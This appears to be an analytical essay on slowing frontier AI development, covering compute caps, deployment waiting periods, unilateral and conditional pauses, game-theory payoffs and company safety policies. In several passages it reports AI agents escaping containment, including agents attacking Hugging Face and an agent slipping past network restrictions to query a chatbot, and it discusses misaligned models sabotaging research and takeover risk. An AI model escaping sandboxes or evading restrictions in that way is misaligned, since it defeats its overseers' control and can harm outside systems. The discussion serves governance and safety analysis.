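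Waiting periods raise fewer questions about how a company divides its chips. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a detailed design. A company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, perhaps starting at 10 and rising to 90. It could keep training the model in the meantime. If the rule also blocked training, companies would submit fewer versions for testing, and algorithmic improvements would accumulate and make the next training run a bigger jump. The AI Futures Project's own, more drastic version would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

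A waiting period has the largest effect if AI is speeding up research quickly, which is also when speed is most dangerous. People who doubt that this will happen can accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect. A waiting period also postpones the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. A cap takes effect at once, but most of the delay it creates comes at lower levels of capability.

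Because of this difference in timing, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that combining the two would be best, political feasibility aside. It rates caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and suggests pushing for whichever is more feasible. It was partly a reply to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers restricting how companies use new models internally. The dispute is smaller than it looks, because a company could break either rule by running forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even waiting periods therefore need outside checks on how companies use their computing power.

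*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also favours limiting research computing power with a hard cap and a progressive tax below the cap. It rejects taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres and six-month training pauses, at least as standalone measures. Lifland's estimate for a six-week pause in pretraining supports its rejection of training pauses.

Regulators could also limit risk directly by letting a company train or use a more capable model only if it can make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptably low. In August the AI Futures Project described a version in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would slow down only when it made them safer, and would have a reason to use safer designs that cost more.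 They could also save most of the slowdown for the end, when the danger is highest and AI systems can help most with safety research.

A 1% monthly limit for each company is less strict than it sounds. The group's example has three companies and a total risk of around 40%, down from 75% at full speed. If each company has a 1% risk every month, independently of the others, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the total would reach 60%. To keep the total from rising, the monthly limit has to fall as the slowdown gets longer.

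In August the group called this approach its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that it needed accurate assessors who could resist pressure from the companies, and that a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. By December the group had published a post titled "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now". Lifland cited that post in disagreeing with Amodei, who is more hopeful about blocking models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. I think the group's change of mind is reasonable. If researchers can't yet estimate the risk to within a factor of several, a regulator would struggle to enforce a limit of 1% a month, whereas an auditor can count days and chips. However, limits on days and chips may slow safe and dangerous work equally.

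### When extra time is useful

Delay improves safety only if people use the extra time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to hold back AI development from progress in making AI safe and from the ability to judge how dangerous it is. A slowdown uses the first, and it reduces risk mostly by leaving more time to improve the other two.

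The time a slowdown buys may be worth more at some stages of AI development than at others. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if it is spent on alignment.

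Amodei also feared in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one in OpenAI's July incident might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, an extra year would at least double the time left before the first very large disasters become possible.

His argument about 2023 is fairly strong for experiments on deception or sabotage, which need models capable of either. It is weaker for other uses of the time. Governments could have spent six months in 2023 training inspectors or negotiating with each other, and neither needs a capable model. The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for starting to slow down moderately now. Its members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown today would help, but they all want to practise slowing down, because companies and governments would learn how to do it and set a precedent.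 Waiting for the perfect moment can also fail, because by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached a given milestone, it may have passed a more dangerous one.

Extra time at today's level can also help if a leader uses it to improve its security. American companies can't yet reliably keep out a major state's spies, so if they race ahead, China might steal the results soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing AI research while speeding up security work could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters.

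Developers can also get more safety research done before the deadline without moving it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research early on, while its capabilities research continues at full speed. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The result depends on how much safety researchers can learn from more computing power, which nobody knows. If their work depends more on slow experiments or time to think, delay is worth more than the model implies.

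People who want a much longer slowdown doubt that a year or two is enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 six authors from the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI's help. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for this, and thinks that even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread are badly inadequate.

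This dispute is partly about the target. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk starts at 40% and halves with every *h* years of well-used time.

| | Risk after two extra years | Time needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 1 | 10% | 5.3 years |
| *h* = 3 | 25% | 16 years |

If *h* is 1, Amodei is right that two years would greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland is right that making it very small would take many years. They would still disagree about whether a 10% risk is low enough to go ahead. If *h* is 3, two years would leave most of the risk in place. Nobody has good evidence for the value of *h*, and it might change over time, because one discovery could make the remaining problems much easier or show that they are harder than expected.

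Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's own proposal would not gain even his year or two. A 60-day waiting period gains about four months before superintelligence, and the 15% cap gains only about a year. Larsen and Dean think that year most likely won't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown in the United States without China could gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

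## Deciding whether to slow down alone

A company can slow down as soon as its managers decide to, while an international agreement could take years to negotiate. But Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that a pause by one lab would change which lab is ahead without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. They also warned that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

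Whether this is true of a particular company depends on who is behind it and how far. A company that stops just before building a dangerous system gives the world some extra time, which reduces the risk, but it also hands first place to the next developer, which may be more careless. To compare the two effects, assume again that the risk is 40% if the first company goes ahead, and that any developer's risk halves with every *h* years of well-used time. If the next developer arrives *m* months later, stopping reduces the risk only if that developer's risk on the original date would have been below

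40% × 2^(*m*/12*h*)

| Lead over the next developer | *h* = 1 | *h* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 44% | 41% |
| 6 months | 57% | 45% |

A company that stops for good with a six-week lead does harm if its successor is even a few points more dangerous. If its lead were six months, it might still reduce the risk by handing over to a much more dangerous developer. The three leading American companies are only weeks apart, so Anthropic's warning is serious for any of them. But each also has an interest in exaggerating how careless the other two are.

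### What a cautious leader can do with its lead

The usual reason for staying in front is that a careful developer can use its lead for safety research and defence. Anthropic gives an example of each. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring. Anthropic's example for defence is Project Glasswing, in which a new model, Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks.

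Both examples needed a very capable model, but neither obviously needed Anthropic to be ahead of OpenAI. A company six weeks behind could have done the same research six weeks later. For software vulnerabilities, the important lead is over whoever would exploit them. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and one American company could pause without shrinking that gap much, because the other two could still find vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Pachocki also expects to need powerful, aligned AI for defence, for instance to stop rogue agents in real time. But in a September post that Willison (2026) quotes, he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

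Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that monitoring a model during training and stopping whenever something looks wrong are both expensive, so a company can afford these precautions only if it has a lead and some market power. Decker expects that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, if everyone's capabilities are public, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though Decker says its views are independent.

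A company can also use a given lead only once. If it pauses now and its rivals catch up, it will have no lead left when AI is more dangerous and a month of research may be worth more. Some people therefore want the cautious companies to save their lead for the end. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) opposes one such plan, which he attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander. Under this plan, the cautious companies would race ahead now and pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They would then work on making one system safe and release it just before anyone else catches up.

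This plan works only if the developer still has a lead when it needs to slow down. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is following roughly this plan on its own and will end up with a lead of less than a month.

Racing to build a lead also leaves less time before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose a company could build a dangerous system in month 24 and its nearest rival in month 25. If the company races harder, it gets there in month 20, but the rival copies some of its methods and gets there in month 22. The company could now pause for two months instead of one before the rival catches up, but the rival arrives three months sooner. The company has given up four months of research on weaker models for one extra month on the most capable one. That could be a good trade if Amodei is right about how much more researchers learn from more capable models. It is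 a bad one if the company then fails to pause because a rival is two months behind and it has an extremely valuable product ready to sell.

### Reasons to stop first

In November 2026, people worried about AI argued over whether to slow down alone, using the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The term covers companies that stop and employees who resign and explain why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends SURA, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, takes a stricter view. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever their competitors do.

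This argument doesn't depend on whether stopping would delay dangerous AI. If it is wrong to take part in something that may destroy the world, it is still wrong when a rival would do it instead. But for the same reason, the argument doesn't show whether stopping would make anyone safer, and it is unlikely to persuade people who believe they reduce the risk by taking part. Amodei believes this about Anthropic. He also thinks stopping AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the benefits are so large.

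Buterin objects to the argument for racing to do good because any developer that is sure it is on the right side can use it, whatever its values are. Racing for thoughtful reasons therefore leads to the same actions as racing for openly nationalistic ones. He would rather people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Tan's model supports his objection, since two players who each trust themselves more than the other both have an extra reason to hurry.

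*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply. His first choice is a pause by everybody, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies may fail to arrange one. Few people in this debate, then, object to a joint pause, and the disagreement is about what a company should do if it can't get one.

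Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), thinks Alexander attacked an unnecessarily drastic kind of pause. He proposes that a company announce that it is stopping capability research and define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everybody else. The company would move people to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If its pause didn't lead others to pause, it would resume training.

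A developer that slows down alone can limit its loss by resuming full speed if its rivals don't follow. If their speed doesn't change, a leader with a six-week lead can pause for six weeks and resume level with the next developer. If it pauses for twelve weeks, it resumes six weeks behind. It is hard to tell whether rivals are following, because a rival may slow down for its own reasons, or say that it has slowed down when it hasn't. A fixed end date would avoid this problem, but rivals could wait for the date to pass.

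A trial pause can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose that losing first place raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that a slowdown by all the leading companies would cut it by 20 points. The pause is worth it if it raises the chance of the wider slowdown by more than 10 percentage points. If losing first place adds only half a point of risk, the threshold falls to 2.5 points.

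Stopping is also more convincing than asking others to stop. Anthropic's June report called for the ability to slow AI development worldwide. Days before publishing it, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing. A Chinese developer might reasonably suspect that a leader asking everyone to slow down is trying to protect its position, but it would have less reason to if the leader had already given up some of its lead.

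### Pausing from behind

A developer that is behind may have a reason of its own to pause. If it is going to lose the race anyway, it may prefer to lose to a leader that isn't rushing.

Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs can test this: 1 for winning safely, 1 − *e* if the rival does, and 0 for a disaster. Suppose that when both race, the follower wins with probability *w* and the winner causes a disaster 30% of the time. If the follower pauses, the leader wins for certain and the risk becomes *r*. Pausing is better for the follower when

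(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*) > 0.7(1 − *e*(1 − *w*))

The table gives the level that *r* has to fall below.

| Follower's chance of winning | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 23% | 2% |
| 30% | 25% | 9% | pausing is never better |

So the follower must have little chance of winning and not care much who wins. Such a developer is hard to find today. The leading American companies are so close that none can be sure of losing. The best Chinese developer has a smaller chance of winning, but the rivalry between the two countries probably makes *e* high. The calculation also ignores the customers and revenue a follower would lose by pausing.

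The argument also requires the leader to respond by taking more care, which it will do only if it can see that the follower has stopped and if nobody else is close behind. If the best Chinese developer paused tomorrow, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be racing each other. The argument would be much stronger late in a race between two developers with a wide gap between them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone in 2026

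OpenAI paused training twice. The first pause followed the July escape, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to count as "critical" under the company's own safety rules.

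According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covered, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic didn't join in, and said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

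Despite the improvements, on September 20 another agent that wasn't allowed to use the internet found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, the end date given in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped.

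Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test. According to 北京商报, it responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and pausing non-essential training. So Anthropic slowed down somewhat because of its own accidents, not because OpenAI had set an example.

OpenAI paused to fix problems in its own systems, not to persuade other companies to slow down. Still, the pauses showed that a leading company can stop for a week or two and remain competitive. By October 23, Astra was level with Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that hasn't yet appeared in its own systems. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since written that pausing hurt the company competitively, according to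 *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They argue that a lab holding back alone can lose ground.

Anthropic's later measures were more deliberate. In September Amodei committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, whatever its competitors did, and the evaluators have since started. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This is the best example so far of one company's restraint spreading to another, though the White House had meanwhile urged the whole industry to take similar steps, so Anthropic may not deserve all the credit. Letting evaluators in is also a much smaller sacrifice than halting research.

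On November 30 Anthropic announced two further steps, one of which was a delay to its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pretraining will start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), the delay is meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei said no incident prompted it. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and that smaller research projects will continue.

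The other step was the 14-day waiting period. Going by the estimates from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock, the waiting period would delay Anthropic by a few weeks, while postponing the run would delay it by only a few days. It is too early to know how other companies will respond.

### Whether Anthropic's steps are too small

Häggström considers the 14-day wait extremely inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days for each one gains 84 days. He deliberately favors Anthropic by assuming that no research happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock's model includes that research and gives 37 days.

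Amodei partly anticipates this complaint in his essay. He calls the waiting period an experiment and "a first small step", and he wants 60 to 90 days for every company. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer period unless competitors do. Lifland's estimates support Amodei on this point. They imply that a wait of about three weeks would use up a six-week lead, and that a longer one would delay Anthropic without delaying the next developer. This won't satisfy Häggström, though, because he thinks Anthropic shouldn't be in the race, so it doesn't matter to him if Anthropic loses its lead.

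Amodei's larger strategy is to start a "Race to the Top", in which he hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to gain this influence, so it draws its competitors into both races. He thinks this is a bad bargain, since he considers the practices inadequate anyway. He also doubts the recruits who tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice. People who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise what it does, so other companies may overestimate how much the practice matters.

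Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. The two agree that a company can set an example from second place, though Amodei thinks the effect is weaker there. The case of the embedded evaluators supports Mowshowitz on this point. OpenAI followed Anthropic within about two months, and the two companies were level for part of that time, so Anthropic didn't need a large lead for a rival to copy it.

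### A test to apply before slowing down alone

A company considering slowing down alone can estimate beforehand whether that is likely to help. It should start with its lead over competitors, counting unreleased models on both sides. If the lead is six weeks, a much longer pause gains little, so the company should plan to pause for weeks, unless it expects others to join or thinks it has a duty to stop regardless.

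The company then needs to name the developer that would take over and estimate how much more dangerous that developer would be. If the difference is a few percentage points, a lead of a few months is probably enough to justify stopping. If it is large, the company would do better to try to persuade that developer first. It should also ask someone outside the company for this estimate, because nearly every developer thinks it is the careful one.

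A company's pause can set an example only if other developers can tell that it is happening. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, so an announcement by itself doesn't prove much. Embedded evaluators could confirm that the company had stopped, which is a good reason to let them in before the pause begins. Verification matters less if the aim is only to fix a security hole, as it was for OpenAI.

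The company also needs to know whether it could restart. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably end that progress for a long time. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) sees little risk of never restarting, and compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never being warm again. Both discuss a halt to all AI development. When one company stops, investors can back its rivals, so it risks its own position more than the future of AI. OpenAI resumed work after two short pauses, but a company that stopped for a year might lose the staff and chips it needed to catch up. It can reduce this risk by keeping both and using them for safety research.

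Finally, the company should write down in advance what would count as failure and when it will check. If rivals hire its researchers, rent its chips and release their next models earlier than expected, its restraint is speeding them up. If nobody else has slowed down by the review date, its example hasn't worked, and the company has to decide whether the safety work alone justifies continuing. Anthropic's delay will be easy to judge. If pretraining starts in January with the model's weights no safer than they were in November, the delay will have failed at its main purpose. If the postponed run is then a bigger jump because of what researchers learned in the meantime, the delay will also have gained very little time.

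## Promising to stop if others stop

A developer that slows down alone has to hope that its rivals notice and follow. It could instead make a conditional commitment, a promise to slow or stop only if named others do the same. The developer gives up much less this way, because it doesn't have to fall behind while the others carry on. Whether such a promise changes anything depends on what the rivals want.

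### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each player prefers to stop if the other stops, but would rather race than stop alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race for superintelligence between the United States and China would be an assurance game, because even the winner would be in great danger. The other country might attack the leader's data centres before the system was ready, the winner might lose control of the system, or the few people in charge of it might use it to take over their own country.

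The table gives one player's payoffs. The assurance game uses the numbers from *The Manhattan Trap*, and the prisoner's dilemma uses the same numbers except for one.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 10 | 10 |
| Only this player races | 12 | 2 |
| Only the other player races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a player thinks the other will stop with probability *q*. In the assurance game, the expected payoff is 10*q* from stopping and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so stopping is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from racing is 12*q* + (1 − *q*), which is always more than 10*q*, so a player does better by racing even when certain that the other will stop.

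*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that each side's checks on the other could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the 11% is so low only because a player who stops alone ends up just one point worse off than if both had raced. In general, stopping pays when *q* is above

loss / (loss + gain)

The loss is what a player gives up by stopping when the other races (here 1 − 0 = 1). The gain is what it gets by stopping instead of racing when the other stops (here 10 − 2 = 8). If the loss were also 8, the player would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would stop.

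The same paper has an example with a much higher threshold. An American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It thinks defeat by China would be as bad as human extinction, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build one.

Grace's small games can produce almost any threshold, depending on the chance *p* that building ends in catastrophe. With those payoffs, a player has to be at least 0.9/*p* − 1 confident that the other will stop:

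| Chance that building ends in catastrophe | Confidence needed before stopping pays |
|---|---|
| 40% | no level is enough |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 13% |

A player who becomes more worried about AI therefore needs less trust in its rival. Evidence that raises a developer's estimate of the risk from 50% to 60% could help an agreement as much as a large improvement in relations. If the estimate is below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and trust doesn't help.

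Having more rivals makes stopping harder. Suppose stopping benefits a player only if everyone else stops, and the others decide independently. A player who needs to be 80% confident that all its rivals will stop must be about 89% confident in each of them if there are two, or 96% if there are five.

### Why a promise is enough in only one of the games

Suppose two players each promise to stop if the other does. In the assurance game, a player who believes the other's promise wants to keep its own, so the promises need no enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player hopes the other will stop but wants to keep racing, because racing alone gives it 12 instead of 10. Each can work out that the other has the same incentive, so neither believes the other's promise.

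In a prisoner's dilemma, something else has to make the promise binding, such as a penalty of more than two points for breaking it. Repeated play can also help, because each player can punish the other later. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt, which is another name for an assurance game. It adds that any change to the payoffs that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. Penalties and checks are therefore worth having even if nobody is sure which game the developers are playing.

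People who favour racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view and rejects it, arguing that supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Whether a conditional promise works also depends on how far apart the players are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each either pause or accept a 15% risk of catastrophe by racing. They are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, as the leading American companies are now. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause whatever the other does, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A conditional promise from the leader is useless in that case, because the follower would race even if it believed the promise.

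### What the companies' policies promise

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise would remove the reason to hurry at the end of a race, but only if OpenAI accepted that the other project was ahead and shared its values, and when three companies are within weeks of each other, any of them can deny being behind.

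In April 2026 Sam Altman published new principles without this promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the new principles don't mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the promise unchanged. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would start such a period.

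By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has since April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions. OpenAI would confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

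Google DeepMind included a broader clause in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's initial promise looked unconditional. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

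In February 2026, Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic also blamed a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution.

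People disagree about how much this changed. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people a different impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

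Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the speed of AI progress.

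- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions. It will delay if it needs to.
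- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments leave out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. If Anthropic built a highly capable model tomorrow, neither promise to delay would likely apply, because its American rivals are too close for it to have a clear lead and it would struggle to show that every competitor was safe. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but rivals can't plan around a promise only to consider pausing.

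The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead by citing its competitors. If a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in the company's decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company also has to describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

### How matching lowers standards

A clause that lets each company relax its safeguards when a rival does can bring every company down to the level of the least cautious. Suppose four developers, left to themselves, would choose safeguards that prevent 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% of the catastrophes their models could cause. If each matches the lowest, they all end up at 40%. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the careless developer limits the fall. If the other three each stay ten points above the lowest, they end up at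 50%, which is still 20 to 40 points below what they would have chosen.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is less strict than it sounds, because a company's own contribution looks small when the world is already dangerous. Suppose a careless developer has created a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each of four others would add an independent 2% risk by relaxing its safeguards. Each can argue that its own change makes little difference, but if all four relax, the total risk rises to 17%.

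Anthropic's argument that the weakest developers set the pace is a good reason to make a pause conditional on rivals pausing too, since a rival that goes ahead can use up the time a pause would have gained. It is a much weaker reason to relax safeguards. If a rival fails to monitor its models for sabotage, Anthropic still reduces the risk by monitoring its own, because a second careless developer would add to the chance of disaster. Anthropic's current policy mostly reflects this difference, since the safeguards it plans for itself don't depend on what others do.

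Matching can also raise standards, as in Anthropic's commitment to copy competitors' better safeguards. A careless rival can't lower a company's standards if the company promises to match only improvements. However, Anthropic's commitment covers only safeguards that burden it no more than they burden the competitor, and it doesn't promise to delay a model to put them in place.

### Public offers to slow down

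At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to stop too. The pause would give regulation and society time to catch up. Hassabis answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). His support depends on a very demanding condition, since a single unwilling company would break it. He also didn't say how long Google DeepMind would stop, or what proof it would want.

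Anthropic went further in June. It wrote that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if all the other leading developers did the same and systems existed to verify this worldwide. It wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Nobody has built the verification systems, so the offer doesn't yet require Anthropic to do anything, though the company promised to help build them.

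Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said the offer wasn't a genuine call to slow down and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never agree to one (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Three months later, Musk backed a call for slower development, although calling for a slowdown is much easier than joining one. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that Anthropic's report never mentions China when it discusses the problem, even though a global pause would be impossible without Beijing.

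Amodei's September essay clarified which steps depend on whom. Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators was unconditional. Limits on the speed of progress would need the other companies in democratic countries to take part, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Only the last step would need China to take part as well.

In November, Amodei rejected a pause, which is hard to reconcile with the June offer to "temporarily pause" unless he had only short pauses in mind. His proposed waiting periods are more modest but more exact. Anthropic's own 14-day wait and its delay to pretraining don't depend on rivals. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

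More detailed terms may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Physicists tried something similar in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised soon after the discovery of fission that a chain reaction might be possible if each uranium atom that split released more than one neutron. In early February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was looking for the same neutrons, and raised the idea of keeping such results private. Joliot-Curie didn't take it up. In March his group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

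Szilard and several colleagues then made a more precise proposal. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove when they had made a discovery, but the journals would delay publication. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, disliked secrecy but went along with the proposal. British physicists were sympathetic. In April the Paris group cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work at another laboratory.

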